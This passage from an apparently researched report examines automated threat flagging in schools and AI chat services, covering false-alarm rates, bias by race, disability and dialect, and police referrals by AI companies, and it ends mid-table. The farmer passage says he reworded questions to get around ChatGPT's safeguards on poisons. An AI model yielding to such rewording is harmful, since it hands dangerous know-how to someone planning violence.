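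Gaggle told the senators that one reviewer checks each flagged item for context and a second confirms the concern before the company contacts a school. The Lawrence alerts had presumably passed both reviews. If so, the Lawrence result suggests that most alerts can still be false alarms after two reviews by people who don't know the student.

Gaggle still produced far fewer false alarms than the district's old keyword filter. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* describes the first few weeks, when the district ran both systems. The filter produced 546,572 hits, most of them false because it couldn't judge context. In the same period, Gaggle made 408 detections and sent 188 alerts, nine of them in its most urgent category. One notification, about threatening language in a student's email account, led to a brief lockdown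 at a high school, after which officials determined that there had been no threat.

Software can also reach a much larger share of students than threat assessment does. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle's software issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students within a year, about 10 percent of the district, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. By comparison, about 0.9 percent of Florida students had a threat assessment in a year, although those assessments covered only threats to others.

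Users of the software estimate a much lower rate of false alarms. In the survey Gaggle commissioned, its customers estimated that a median of 15 percent of their alerts were false positives, and users of other products estimated 20 percent. Lawrence may be an unusually bad case, and districts may define a false alarm differently. But the Lawrence figure comes from records of individual alerts, while the survey relied on general impressions.

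The same respondents put false negatives at zero. The survey expressed false negatives as a percentage of alerts, which makes little sense because a missed case doesn't produce an alert. School staff also have no way to know about most of the students the software missed.

Researchers at RAND studied these tools as a way to prevent suicide and interviewed school staff, parents and others. They heard about students whom the software had brought to a school's attention for the first time, and they concluded that monitoring could be useful, K-12 Dive reports. But they wrote in Time in early 2024 that no study had followed up on flagged students to find out who had really been at risk, or counted the at-risk students the software missed. Their recommendations include tracking false positives, discipline and police involvement after each alert, according to District Administration. Lurye found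 that companies still did not disclose their false-alert rates in 2025, so the public can learn them only where a school district keeps its own count.

Gaggle, a vendor, reported 89,272 emailed alerts and 3,334 emergency phone calls about violence toward others in the 2020–21 school year. Another vendor, GoGuardian, advertises more than 50,000 alerts about threats and violence in 2025. It also counts more than 122,000 alerts for "active planning," of which it escalated over 7,000, or about 6 percent. Neither company's totals show how many of the students were dangerous, and false alarms increase the number of alerts a company can advertise.

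Many products may not have a second stage. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* reports that 71 percent of the companies in its sample used AI to flag students and only 43 percent used human review teams. At least 28 percent therefore used AI without a review team, unless some had teams they did not mention. In the chatbot example, removing the reviewers would leave more than a thousand harmless people flagged for every planner.

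### When a false alarm is cheap

Defenders of these systems reasonably reply that a false alarm does little damage if the response is mild. A counselor in Vancouver told reporters that an alert gives her a chance to meet a student she might not otherwise know. Another counselor, interviewed in Route Fifty's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* (2024), had received false alarms about song lyrics and anime but still thought the software was important. Some students flagged by mistake will have other problems that a counselor can help with.

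The tolerable error rate therefore depends on the response. Suppose that responding to a real planner does B units of good, and responding to a harmless person does C units of harm. If p is the positive predictive value, the response is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. When p is 7 percent, B has to be at least 14 times C.

That test is sometimes easy to pass. Many people would accept 14 unnecessary police visits to stop a murder. But B also depends on how often the response works. If a visit stops only one planned attack in 10, the police will visit about 139 harmless people for each attack they prevent. And if some visits end in an arrest or a forced hospital stay, as some school software alerts have, C is much larger than it would be if every visit were just an awkward conversation at the door.

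At the other extreme, a system can ask the user whether its alarm is correct. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) describes Alongside, a wellness app for schools whose chatbot does this when the app's software detects a possible danger to the student or someone else. The chatbot tells the student that it is concerned about serious harm and asks, "did I get that right?" If the student says yes, the chatbot asks what is happening. If the danger is severe, the app directs the student to a hotline, helps with a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours.

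A student who is flagged by mistake has to tap a screen once, and a stranger reads the chat. A school could tolerate hundreds of such errors for each real case. A student planning an attack can say no, so the clinician's review still matters. The study measured students' distress but did not test the flags' accuracy.

The reply is weaker when the organization that raises the alarm doesn't control what happens next. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the company wants schools to step in before a problem reaches the police, but a school can call the police anyway. False alarms also create sensitive records. When reporters requested documents about Gaggle from the Vancouver district, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student files that had no password protection, according to The Independent.

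False alarms take up staff time, too. In Lawrence, alerts arrived at night and on weekends, some went to mental health staff who hadn't been trained on the system, and the superintendent apologized. A needless alert takes a counselor a few minutes, but someone who has opened dozens of alerts about college essays may read the next one less carefully.

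## Who gets flagged, and are they treated equally afterwards?

False alarms do more damage when they repeatedly affect the same people. In schools, Black students and students with disabilities are much more likely than others to have a threat assessment. After an assessment, though, schools discipline them at fairly similar rates to other students.

Unfairness can enter when someone decides whom to report and when the school decides how to respond. AI companies make the same two decisions, when software flags a conversation and when staff choose a response, but outsiders have almost no data on either.

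### How equal treatment can leave a large gap

Suppose a district has two groups of 10,000 students, A and B. Teachers and classmates report 200 students from group A and 100 from group B, and all of them are assessed. The district suspends a quarter of the assessed students in each group, 50 from group A and 25 from group B. Students in group A are therefore twice as likely overall to be assessed and then suspended, but a researcher who looks only at assessed students will find the same suspension rate in both groups.

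Whether this is unfair depends on why people reported more students from group A. If those students made twice as many threats of the same kind, the reports reflect what happened. Suppose instead that both groups behaved the same way, but 100 of the reports about group A concerned harmless remarks that nobody would have reported from group B. A fair school would clear those 100 students and suspend 25 of the other 100, for a suspension rate of 12.5 percent in group A. A rate of 25 percent in both groups would then mean that the school was treating group A more harshly. Equal rates after an assessment are therefore reassuring only if the reports about the two groups were comparable.

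### Who gets assessed in Florida

Maeng's Florida data for 2021–22 cover both decisions, and the table shows who had an assessment. An individual education plan (IEP) sets out the special education services a school must give a student with a disability.

| Group | Share of enrollment | Share of assessments | Share of the group assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black students | 21.2% | 36.5% | 1.5% |
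| Hispanic students | 36.3% | 22.9% | 0.56% |
| White students | 35.3% | 36.5% | 0.92% |
| Students with an IEP | 14.6% | 33.0% | 2.1% |

Schools assessed Black students at about 1.7 times the rate of White students, and students with an IEP at roughly three times the rate of students without one. Another 9 percent of the assessed students had a 504 plan, which provides accommodations for a disability. *Referral rates for school threat assessment* (Cornell, Kerere and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar share of students with disabilities, 41 percent, in a statewide sample of 15,301 assessments.

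These gaps could come from biased reporting, from real differences in how often students make threats, or from both. Maeng wrote in 2024 that no study had tried to determine which. The Learning Policy Institute is more definite, writing that "existing biases often influenced the rates of referrals." That may well be true, but a gap in referral rates isn't enough to establish it.

A rough check for bias in reporting would be to compare how often teams find no threat when the reported student is Black and when the student is not. If people report Black students for more trivial reasons, teams should find no threat in a larger share of their cases. The comparison would miss any bias that teams share with the people who report students.

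### What happens after an assessment

The differences after an assessment are smaller. The odds ratios below compare each group with White students and adjust for grade, sex, disability, eligibility for free or reduced-price meals, and the team's classification of the threat.

| Outcome | White | Black | Hispanic | Odds ratio, Black students | Odds ratio, Hispanic students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
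| Out-of-school suspension | 25.9% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 1.19 (not significant) | 1.19 |
| Expulsion | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.40 | 1.10 (not significant) |
| Change of placement | 7.2% | 11.1% | 13.9% | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| Arrest, court charge or detention | 1.8% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.97 (not significant) | 1.01 (not significant) |

In the last row, Black students were twice as likely as White students to face legal action after an assessment, and the difference disappears only after adjustment. Differences in age or in the seriousness of the threats may legitimately explain some of it. But teams use their own judgment to classify threats, and if they are quicker to call a Black student's threat serious, adjusting for the classification hides that bias. The analysis also compares students only with others in the same district, so it leaves out any gap that arises because more Black students live in districts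 that readily bring charges.

Schools did not suspend or expel assessed students with disabilities more often than other assessed students. They suspended 27.6 percent of those with an individualized education program (IEP) and 28 percent of those without one, and students with an IEP had roughly half the odds of expulsion.

Cornell, Maeng and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral threat assessment and equity in exclusionary school discipline*, analyzed about 19,000 assessed students in 1,700 Florida schools with a different statistical model. They found slightly higher suspension rates for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, but no difference in expulsions or placement changes. Maeng's report found nearly the reverse for Black students, with significant differences in expulsions and placement changes but not in suspensions. Which outcome shows a gap seems to depend on the model,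 so no single odds ratio deserves much weight. The gaps are small in both analyses.

An earlier Virginia study, *Racial/ethnic parity in disciplinary consequences using student threat assessment*, found no racial disparities in suspensions, transfers or legal action among 1,836 assessed students. The best predictors of punishment were whether the student had a weapon and whether the team classified the threat as serious.

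### The comparison with ordinary discipline

Cornell and Maeng's group argues that threat assessment compares well with ordinary school discipline, which has much larger racial gaps. In Florida, Black students were 1.57 times as likely as White students to be suspended for any reason, but only 1.04 times as likely after a threat assessment.

However, the 1.57 ratio compares suspensions per enrolled student, while the 1.04 ratio compares suspensions per assessed student and so leaves out the gap in who gets assessed. Per enrolled student, schools suspended about 41 in 10,000 Black students and 24 in 10,000 White students after a threat assessment, a ratio of about 1.7, which is slightly larger than in ordinary discipline.

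Expulsions look worse on the same basis, with a ratio of about 2.6. Maeng gives the ratio for expulsions in general as 2.4 in one part of the report and 1.6 in another. These figures don't support the claim that threat assessment narrows racial gaps, but they also don't show that it widens them, because there were few expulsions and the general discipline data come from the previous school year, during the pandemic.

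The argument is stronger for disability. Per enrolled student, students with an IEP were about 3.2 times as likely as others to be suspended after an assessment. In the 2017–18 federal data that Maeng cites, students in special education were 6.4 times as likely as others to be suspended in general.

Cornell's 2012 trial provides stronger evidence that Black students can benefit. According to Maeng, suspensions and transfers fell for both Black and White students at the trained schools. In the invented district, halving suspensions in both groups would reduce them from 50 to 25 in group A and from 25 to about 12 in group B. Students in group A would still be twice as likely to be suspended, but 25 fewer of them would be.

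### Students with disabilities in Albuquerque

Albuquerque's public schools used their own threat assessment procedure instead of CSTAG. In October 2019, the news organization Searchlight New Mexico reported that students in special education made up 18 percent of the district's enrollment but were the subject of 56 percent of its 834 threat assessments in 2018–19. Black students made up 2.6 percent of enrollment and were the subject of 9.6 percent of assessments.

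One case involved an autistic seven-year-old who weighed about 50 pounds. When a teaching assistant took a tablet from him, he tried to jab her with pencils, bit an adult who restrained him, and hit a teacher on the head with a whiteboard, drawing blood. The next day, the school rated him a "high-level threat," though not an imminent one. The form described him as "extremely manipulative" and possibly "superficially charming." His parents said nobody had questioned them for the assessment.

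The incident was serious, and the injured teacher later testified to post-traumatic stress. But the school had known about the boy's autism for months and hadn't written the plan that was supposed to tell staff how to respond to his behavior. A team that asked what had set him off would have found an obvious cause that the school could fix.

The director of the district's program thought the high share of special education students made sense, because many of them say frightening things and don't know how to communicate appropriately. If so, schools should expect many false alarms among these students and be slow to treat their alarming language as a sign of danger. Kristen Harper of the research institute Child Trends objected that the district's forms listed certain disabilities as reasons to consider a student threatening. On such a form, a diagnosis raises a student's rating regardless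 of what the student has done.

Albuquerque is one district with its own forms, so its figures don't show how CSTAG works. But the wider research on disability is also less reassuring than the Florida results. At the National Academies workshop in 2024, Joshua Hendrix of RTI International presented a review of 32 studies of school threat assessment. Black students and students in special education were overrepresented among those assessed. The studies generally found no racial disparities in outcomes, but they disagreed about special education. Several found similar outcomes for students in special and general education, while others found that teams were more likely to classify special education students' threats as serious, or that schools were more likely to suspend them.

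Meghan Whittaker of the US Department of Education gave the workshop a possible reason. Threat assessment systems often count low attendance, past behavior problems and being bullied as warning signs, all of which are more common among children with disabilities. Another speaker, Frank Straub of Safe and Sound Schools, listed features of autism that can cause trouble at school, including fixation on a topic and black-and-white thinking. Fixation is also one of the TRAP-18's warning behaviors, so an assessor could mistake an autistic person's lifelong interest for a growing obsession. Straub advised treating autism as context for the behavior, not as its cause.

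Some advocates object to the method itself. The National Disability Rights Network's *The Problems with Threat Assessments in Schools* argues that threat assessment bypasses discipline codes that some districts wrote to limit subjective, biased decisions. This is a drawback of replacing fixed rules with judgment, but a zero-tolerance rule would also have removed the seven-year-old.

### How software reads dialect and other languages

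*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews older studies that found large differences by dialect in automated moderation. In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Another team found that a widely used scoring service rated the accounts of some well-known drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists, apparently because it scored their mock insults as real ones.

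Newer systems still have related problems. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems, from a keyword list to two current language models built for moderation, in 11 languages. The test cases included pairs with the same charged word, such as an insult that uses "queer" and the sentence "We fought hard for queer rights." In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating hateful cases from harmless ones.

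More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet. The gap between the best-served and worst-served languages therefore grew as the systems improved. The study covered hateful content rather than threats, and two of its three authors work for the company Tuteliq AB.

One of its findings applies to any screening system. If a company reports only false positives, speakers of the language its system reads worst can appear to be the most fairly treated. A system that barely understands a language may flag almost nothing in it, so its speakers face few false alarms but also get little protection from real threats.

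A user's chance of being flagged also depends on which model a company chooses. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, raised false alarms on 85 percent of harmless content and missed 8 percent of harmful content. Models with fewer false alarms tended to miss more harmful content. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), two moderation models agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.60), but a third, Llama-Guard, agreed with them much less (kappas of 0.34 and 0.30). Much of that disagreement probably comes from differing definitions, since Llama-Guard's categories give heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property.

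### Language models and ambiguous cases

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test to a threat decision. The researchers gave 11 language models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked them to rate each call's priority on a five-level scale. Each call had two versions that differed in one detail, such as a description of the suspect as a Black man or a mention of Islamic dress. The researchers ran 15 such pairs in English and Mandarin and collected 19,800 ratings.

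In calls about violence in progress, the detail barely changed the rating. In ambiguous calls, it shifted the rating by an average of 0.21 levels, about the same as moving one call in five up or down a level. The average shift across all calls was largest for Muslim appearance or names (0.19), followed by gender (0.12) and race (0.08).

Only some of the shifts went in the direction that simple prejudice would predict. When a man left a backpack in a subway station, signs that he was Muslim raised the average priority by 0.39 levels in English. When a man with a backpack lingered near a monument, the same signs lowered it by 0.23, mainly because a few models lowered it sharply. A caller who had been followed home got a lower average priority in English if the man following them was Black. That may be overcorrection for racial bias, and it could leave the caller waiting longer for help.

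Guey and colleagues tested how models respond to a description of somebody else, whereas a chatbot company judges what users write themselves. The models are also no longer the latest. Still, the result is worrying for companies that scan chats. An explicit plan to kill is easy to recognize. The hard decisions concern ambiguous messages, and those are the cases where identity affected the ratings in this test.

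A user's dialect may affect flagging more than their stated race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models described African Americans fairly positively when the text named their race, but negatively when only the dialect suggested it. The difference was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. A company could therefore add the words "Black man" to its test messages, find no bias, and still have a system that treats Black users' own writing as more threatening.

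Training may contribute to this. Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers and steer it toward those that people prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences about 4 percent less accurately on African American Language than on mainstream White English, and often gave text in the dialect lower scores. They did not test threatening text.

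The evidence on autistic users is also indirect. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) argues that safety training builds in majority norms and penalizes other ways of communicating. It counts frustration, dark humor and blunt criticism of institutions as part of authentic autistic expression. In *Beyond Keywords* (2025), four language models asked to identify prejudice against autistic people often relied on keywords instead of context. A model with both weaknesses could easily misread an autistic user's bleak joke about a school or an employer as a threat, but neither study asked models to rate threats.

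Fiction causes similar trouble. School monitoring has raised false alarms about homework and song lyrics. These studies do not show how much higher a model rates the threat in the same message when it comes from a novelist, someone writing in a second language, a political radical, a devout believer quoting scripture or a person describing psychotic symptoms.

### What the companies' figures leave out

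OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals in a quarter but didn't break them down by users' language, race or disability. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its software flags some groups too often, or whether its reviewers correct the software's mistakes or add their own. Schools aren't much more open. Few states require them to report full data on threat assessments, including students' demographics, according to the Learning Policy Institute.

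A chatbot company usually doesn't know a user's race or diagnosis, and collecting that information would create new privacy risks. But it does know which language the user writes in, so it could publish the number of flags in each language and the share that reviewers dismissed. An unusually high share of dismissals in one language would suggest that the software flags that language too readily. Native speakers should recheck a sample, because the figures would look normal if reviewers misread the language in the same way as the software.

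Companies could adapt Guey and colleagues' method to test whether dialect and disability affect flagging, without knowing anything about their users. They would write an ambiguous message, a clearly harmless one and one that shows real planning, put each into several dialects and styles, and compare how often the software flags each version. The messages that show real planning are important because a system can avoid false alarms about a group by ignoring its members' threats, many of which may be against other members of the group.

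A company could also use the same messages to test its human reviewers. In research that Sabadin and colleagues cite, people who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to label it offensive. The company could give its reviewers similar guidance, but a note about dialect also hints at the user's race and might make some reviewers more suspicious.

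## What happens when police are brought in?

A mistaken flag harms a user most when the company calls the police, because the company has no say in what happens next. Officers decide how to approach the person, prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and a doctor may decide whether the person can leave a hospital.

The results depend heavily on local law and practice. Few of the students assessed by Florida's school teams faced charges, whereas Tennessee, which treats a threat against a school as a serious crime, has arrested hundreds of children in a year. The public knows of only a few referrals by AI companies. In one, a person was charged with a felony over two messages, and in another, a man spent 54 days in custody without charge.

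### Teams that include an officer

A school resource officer who sits on a threat assessment team can hear a student's explanation before anyone considers an arrest. Maeng reports that of the students assessed in Florida in 2021–22, 1.8 percent faced charges, 0.7 percent were arrested, and 0.1 percent went to juvenile detention. With 23,135 cases that year, that is roughly 400 charges and 160 arrests.

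Teams called 4.7 percent of cases very serious. Even if every charge came from those cases, more than 60 percent of the students in them were not charged. Older students and those who had made more serious threats were more likely to face legal action. Girls were also more likely to face it than boys after adjustment for other factors, though the reason is not obvious.

These figures don't prove that the teams kept arrests down, because Maeng had no comparison group of similar threats handled without a team. But Florida's officers could legally have arrested many more students, since a written threat to kill someone is a second-degree felony there, whether or not the writer has a plan.

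Local officials can use that power very differently. In September 2024, the sheriff of Volusia County, Florida, published video of deputies leading an 11-year-old boy to a cell over an alleged school shooting threat. Florida replaced CSTAG with a new state model in 2024, so the low rates come from the earlier system.

### Tennessee's threat laws

In March 2023, an attacker killed three children and three adults at the Covenant School in Nashville. Tennessee then required a one-year expulsion for any student who threatened mass violence at school. In July 2024, the state raised the matching criminal offense from a misdemeanor to a felony. The offense covers reckless threats, so prosecutors don't have to show that a child meant to carry one out. State law also requires anyone who learns of such a threat to report it to the police.

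A Tennessee school has to find that a student's threat was valid before expelling the student. Criminal law has no equivalent requirement, so police can arrest a child whose threat the school has already dismissed.

Tennessee police made 518 arrests of children under the threats law in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, before the felony took effect, according to court data reported by the Associated Press. Seventy-one of the children were between 7 and 11 years old. Tennessee has about a million public school students, so this is roughly five arrests per 10,000 students. In the Florida districts that Maeng studied, fewer than two students per 10,000 faced charges after a threat assessment. The two counts come from different years and kinds of records, but Tennessee's covers only one offense, so the true gap may be larger.

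ProPublica and the Nashville radio station WPLN described one such arrest in *A 13-Year-Old With Autism Got Arrested After His Backpack Sparked Fear* (2024). The boy told a teacher that the school would blow up if anyone looked in his bag. Police found a stuffed bunny in the bag and arrested him anyway. The law made an exception for students with an intellectual disability, but not for those with autism.

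Lurye, who also reported on the false alarms in Lawrence, Kansas, described another arrest that began with monitoring software. Friends of a 13-year-old Tennessee girl had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked in the online chat about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning.

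The girl's mother told Lurye that officers questioned and strip-searched her daughter, who spent the night in a cell. A court later confined the girl to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and had a psychologist evaluate her. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the message as a teachable moment.

A CSTAG team would have asked the girl and her friends what she meant and very probably classified the threat as transient. Tennessee's duty to report and broad definition of the offense let a police officer act before anyone had done this. A company that refers a user to the police there, or in a place with similar laws, can't assume that someone else will sort jokes from plans before an arrest.

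### Police visits to people in crisis

Some of the people AI companies report are suicidal or mentally ill. The Brazilian farmer OpenAI reported had told ChatGPT he was thinking of shooting at the police so that they would kill him. Sending armed officers to someone in that state of mind could cause the death it is supposed to prevent.

A 2022 Washington Post investigation counted 178 people whom American police shot dead between 2019 and 2021 after being called to help them. Without a reliable national count of welfare checks, nobody can calculate the risk per visit. It is probably small, since officers make many such visits.

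*Measuring Disparities in Police Use of Force and Injury Among Persons With Serious Mental Illness* (Laniyonu and Goff, 2021) combined police records with local estimates of how many people have a serious mental illness. It estimated that these people were 11.6 times as likely as others to experience police force and 10.7 times as likely to be injured by police. Part of the difference is due to their more frequent contact with police.

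Edwards, Lee and Esposito (2019), in *Risk of Being Killed by Police Use of Force in the United States by Age, Race–Ethnicity, and Sex*, estimated that police kill about one in every 1,000 Black men over a lifetime, around 2.5 times the rate for white men. If a company's software flags Black users too readily, the people most endangered by police visits will also receive the most needless ones.

Specialist training for officers is the most common remedy in the United States, but the evidence for it is weak. Rogers, McNiel and Binder (2019), in *Effectiveness of Police Crisis Intervention Training Programs*, found that officers were more satisfied and confident after training, but found little evidence of fewer arrests, fewer injuries or less use of force.

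Another approach is to send someone other than the police. Denver's STAR program, which began in June 2020, sends a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some emergency calls. It answered 748 calls in its first six months, and none led to an arrest. In *A Community Response Approach to Mental Health and Substance Abuse Crises Reduced Crime*, Dee and Pyne (2022) compared the police precincts that had the program with those that didn't, before and after it began. Reports of minor offenses such as trespassing and public disorder fell by 34 percent, with no detectable change in violent crime.

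Some of that fall may reflect record-keeping, because a clinician who finds someone trespassing doesn't write up an offense. The person still benefits from avoiding a criminal record. However, STAR took only calls that did not involve weapons, threats or serious violence, so it provides good evidence for sending unarmed help to someone in distress, but almost none about how to respond when someone tells a chatbot he has bought a gun.

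For those cases, a joint team of police and clinicians is a more realistic choice. Puntis and colleagues (2018) reviewed 26 studies of these teams in *A Systematic Review of Co-responder Models of Police Mental Health 'Street' Triage*. Some of the studies found that police detained fewer people under mental health laws, but the research was too weak to establish how well the teams work. The British center for fixated people uses a related arrangement and has had encouraging before-and-after results. A company making a referral usually can't choose who responds, but it can tell the police that the person seems suicidal or psychotic, so the police can send a clinician if they have one.

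Crisis lines have more experience than AI companies with sending help to people who haven't asked for it. The US suicide line, 988, tells counselors to seek the caller's cooperation first and to send emergency services without it only as a last resort. The federal agency that oversees the line says fewer than 2 percent of contacts lead to an emergency response.

Counselors send emergency services much more often when they judge a caller to be at imminent risk. Gould and colleagues studied 491 such calls at eight centers in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016). Counselors got the caller to take part in a plan to stay safe in about 76 percent of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about 25 percent.

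The study relied on the counselors' own reports and didn't follow the callers afterward, so it can't show whether the unwanted visits saved lives. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear such a visit, so Trans Lifeline, a hotline run by transgender people, refuses to send emergency services without consent. A crisis counselor can ask questions and gain a caller's agreement, and in most of the calls studied that was enough. OpenAI's published process for threats to others doesn't include such a conversation between its reviewers and the user.

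### When a visit ends in a hospital

A police visit can also lead to involuntary hospitalization, where a hospital keeps someone without their consent because a doctor considers them dangerous to themselves or others. Lurye reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations over four years, or about one for every seven alerts.

The best study of cases where the need for hospitalization is unclear found that hospitalizing the person was the riskier choice. *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), by Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy, examined emergency evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where police, relatives and others can have a person brought in and a doctor then decides whether to hold them for up to five days.

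Emanuel and colleagues compared the patients of doctors who hospitalize more readily with the patients of doctors who do so less readily. Patients get whichever doctor is on duty, so the two groups should be similar on average, and a difference in their later outcomes can be traced to the decision to hospitalize. Simply comparing people who were and weren't hospitalized would mislead, because doctors tend to hospitalize the sickest patients.

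As an invented example, suppose strict doctors hospitalize 80 percent of their patients and lenient doctors hospitalize 60 percent. If 6 percent of the strict doctors' patients later face violent crime charges, against 5 percent of the lenient doctors' patients, then 20 more hospitalizations per 100 patients lead to one more person being charged. Hospitalization therefore raises the risk by 1/20, or five percentage points, for patients whose treatment depended on which doctor they saw.

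Hospitalization nearly doubled the probability that these borderline patients would be charged with a violent crime in the next three months. It also more than doubled their probability of dying by suicide or overdose. Emanuel and colleagues found evidence that a hospital stay disrupted people's housing and earnings, which may explain part of the harm.

The result doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would hospitalize, and hospitalization may well save many of their lives. It also comes from a single county, and charges are an imperfect measure of violence. But many referrals based on chat logs will involve borderline cases, and the result is strong evidence against assuming that a forced hospital stay is harmless in such cases.

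### Two messages to Claude in Florida

At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office right now. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that she wrote again at 1:07 the next morning, saying that this was the "last chance" and that she had gotten a new gun that day.

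Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the arrest report. Anthropic's automated systems flagged the messages and passed them to human reviewers because of their severity, and the company then alerted law enforcement. Deputies went to the woman's home and detained her without incident. When the article appeared in early October, Anthropic had not confirmed how it handled her conversation, so this account comes from the police.

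She faces a charge of making a written threat of violence, which carries a maximum penalty of 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The local sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude like a "diary." *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a report by local broadcaster WINK News that Anthropic had judged the threat credible. The press does not appear to have reported a plea or a verdict since early October.

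Anthropic had good reason to worry about the messages, in which she named a target, claimed to have a weapon and suggested that time was short. But she had written "right now" about 20 hours before the second message, and evidently had not attacked anyone in between. The police could find out whether she really had a gun, which a reviewer could not do by reading the chat.

Her criminal case is different because the charge doesn't depend on whether she had a gun or a plan. Florida's law covers written threats sent in any way that allows another person to see them. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors must also show that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat. Someone who believed she was writing in a diary could argue that she didn't expect any person to read it. Prosecutors could reply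 that Anthropic warns users about human review in its published policies.

That defense would matter much less to the company's decision. A private note can reveal a real plan, and a person who thinks nobody is reading may be more honest about it. So a referral could be reasonable even if a court later found the messages were not a crime.

### The farmer in Brazil

In June 2026, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer whom they accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), the most detailed account, reports that he had exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months about killing the boy, attacking other people and then killing himself. In one message, he said he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, but the person had refused because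 the victim was a child.

OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which notified the Brazilian authorities. The cybercrime unit of Brazil's justice ministry sent the case to the state police on June 16, who arrested him at his rural home three days later. Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, said they gave the case priority because the father allegedly planned to kill his son before June 20.

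Andrade also said everything OpenAI provided was "corroborated" when officers reached the scene. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, which they took as a possible sign of suicidal intent. Investigators say the man had researched poisons, including ricin, and had reworded his questions to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. He had little or no contact with his son beyond paying child support, and they suspect that resentment over the payments was one motive.

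The farmer denies that he meant to harm the boy. His lawyer, Pedro Paulo Pessi, says his client was talking nonsense to a chatbot, and that everyone would go to jail if that were a crime. Rijo reports that the defense also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If true, this is a serious objection, because the replies could show what prompted a message and whether the chatbot had encouraged him. In *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, Diniz (2026) reports that Brazilian experts also stressed the need to examine the full conversation.

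He left custody on August 13, after 54 days, because of delays in the investigation. The police had not cleared him. When the BBC published its account in mid-September, he faced no charges, but the investigation was still open. He had to wear an electronic monitor and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. No later report appears to have announced charges or an end to the case.

Under Brazilian law, planning or preparing an offense is normally not a crime until the person begins to carry it out. Investigators were therefore searching his phone for evidence of concrete steps, such as contact with a hired killer, and waiting for forensic tests on the items from his home. In Florida, prosecutors could charge a woman over her words alone. The same kind of referral can therefore lead to a felony charge in one place and a long detention without charge in another.

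Andrade's claim that the report was confirmed is only partly convincing. The search supported the view that the farmer was in a dangerous state of mind, and the bottles may turn out to contain poison. But the police had not yet shown that he had approached a killer or taken any other step toward the murder. Even so, this is one of the two cases OpenAI cited to support its referrals.

The referral looks justified on the reported facts. The messages named a child and gave a motive and, according to the police, a date only days away. It would have been unreasonable to ask the boy's family to wait for forensic tests. The detention is harder to defend. A ban on contact and an electronic monitor might have protected the boy from the start, and it isn't clear why those measures were adequate in August but not in June. They would have done less to protect the other people the suspect talked of attacking.

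A second, similar case from Brazil could be confused with the first. In August, Радио Азаттык's *В Бразилии задержали мужчину, обсуждавшего с ChatGPT убийство своего сына* reported the detention of a 43-year-old man who had allegedly discussed with ChatGPT for several months how to kill his 14-year-old son and avoid paying child support.

### Threats against a company's own staff

In the cases from Florida and Brazil, the alleged targets had no connection with the AI company. When a user threatens the company's employees, the company is both the reporter and the possible victim. Anthropic reported threats against its executives and employees to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to police records obtained by the San Francisco Standard and cited in the San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). In five of the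 nine cases, the user had made the threat in a conversation with Claude or the company's customer support service.

Details of three of these cases are public, as are those of a later one in South Korea.

| Date in 2026 | What the user wrote | What Anthropic's staff told police | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | He would come to the office with his pistol, after a dispute over a refund | The threat was credible because he had a history of violence, though he was in Oklahoma | He says he still uses Claude |
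| July 29 | The user would bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon | The threat was not credible, since no attack had occurred | Anthropic filed a report the next day; it is unclear whether police arrested anyone |
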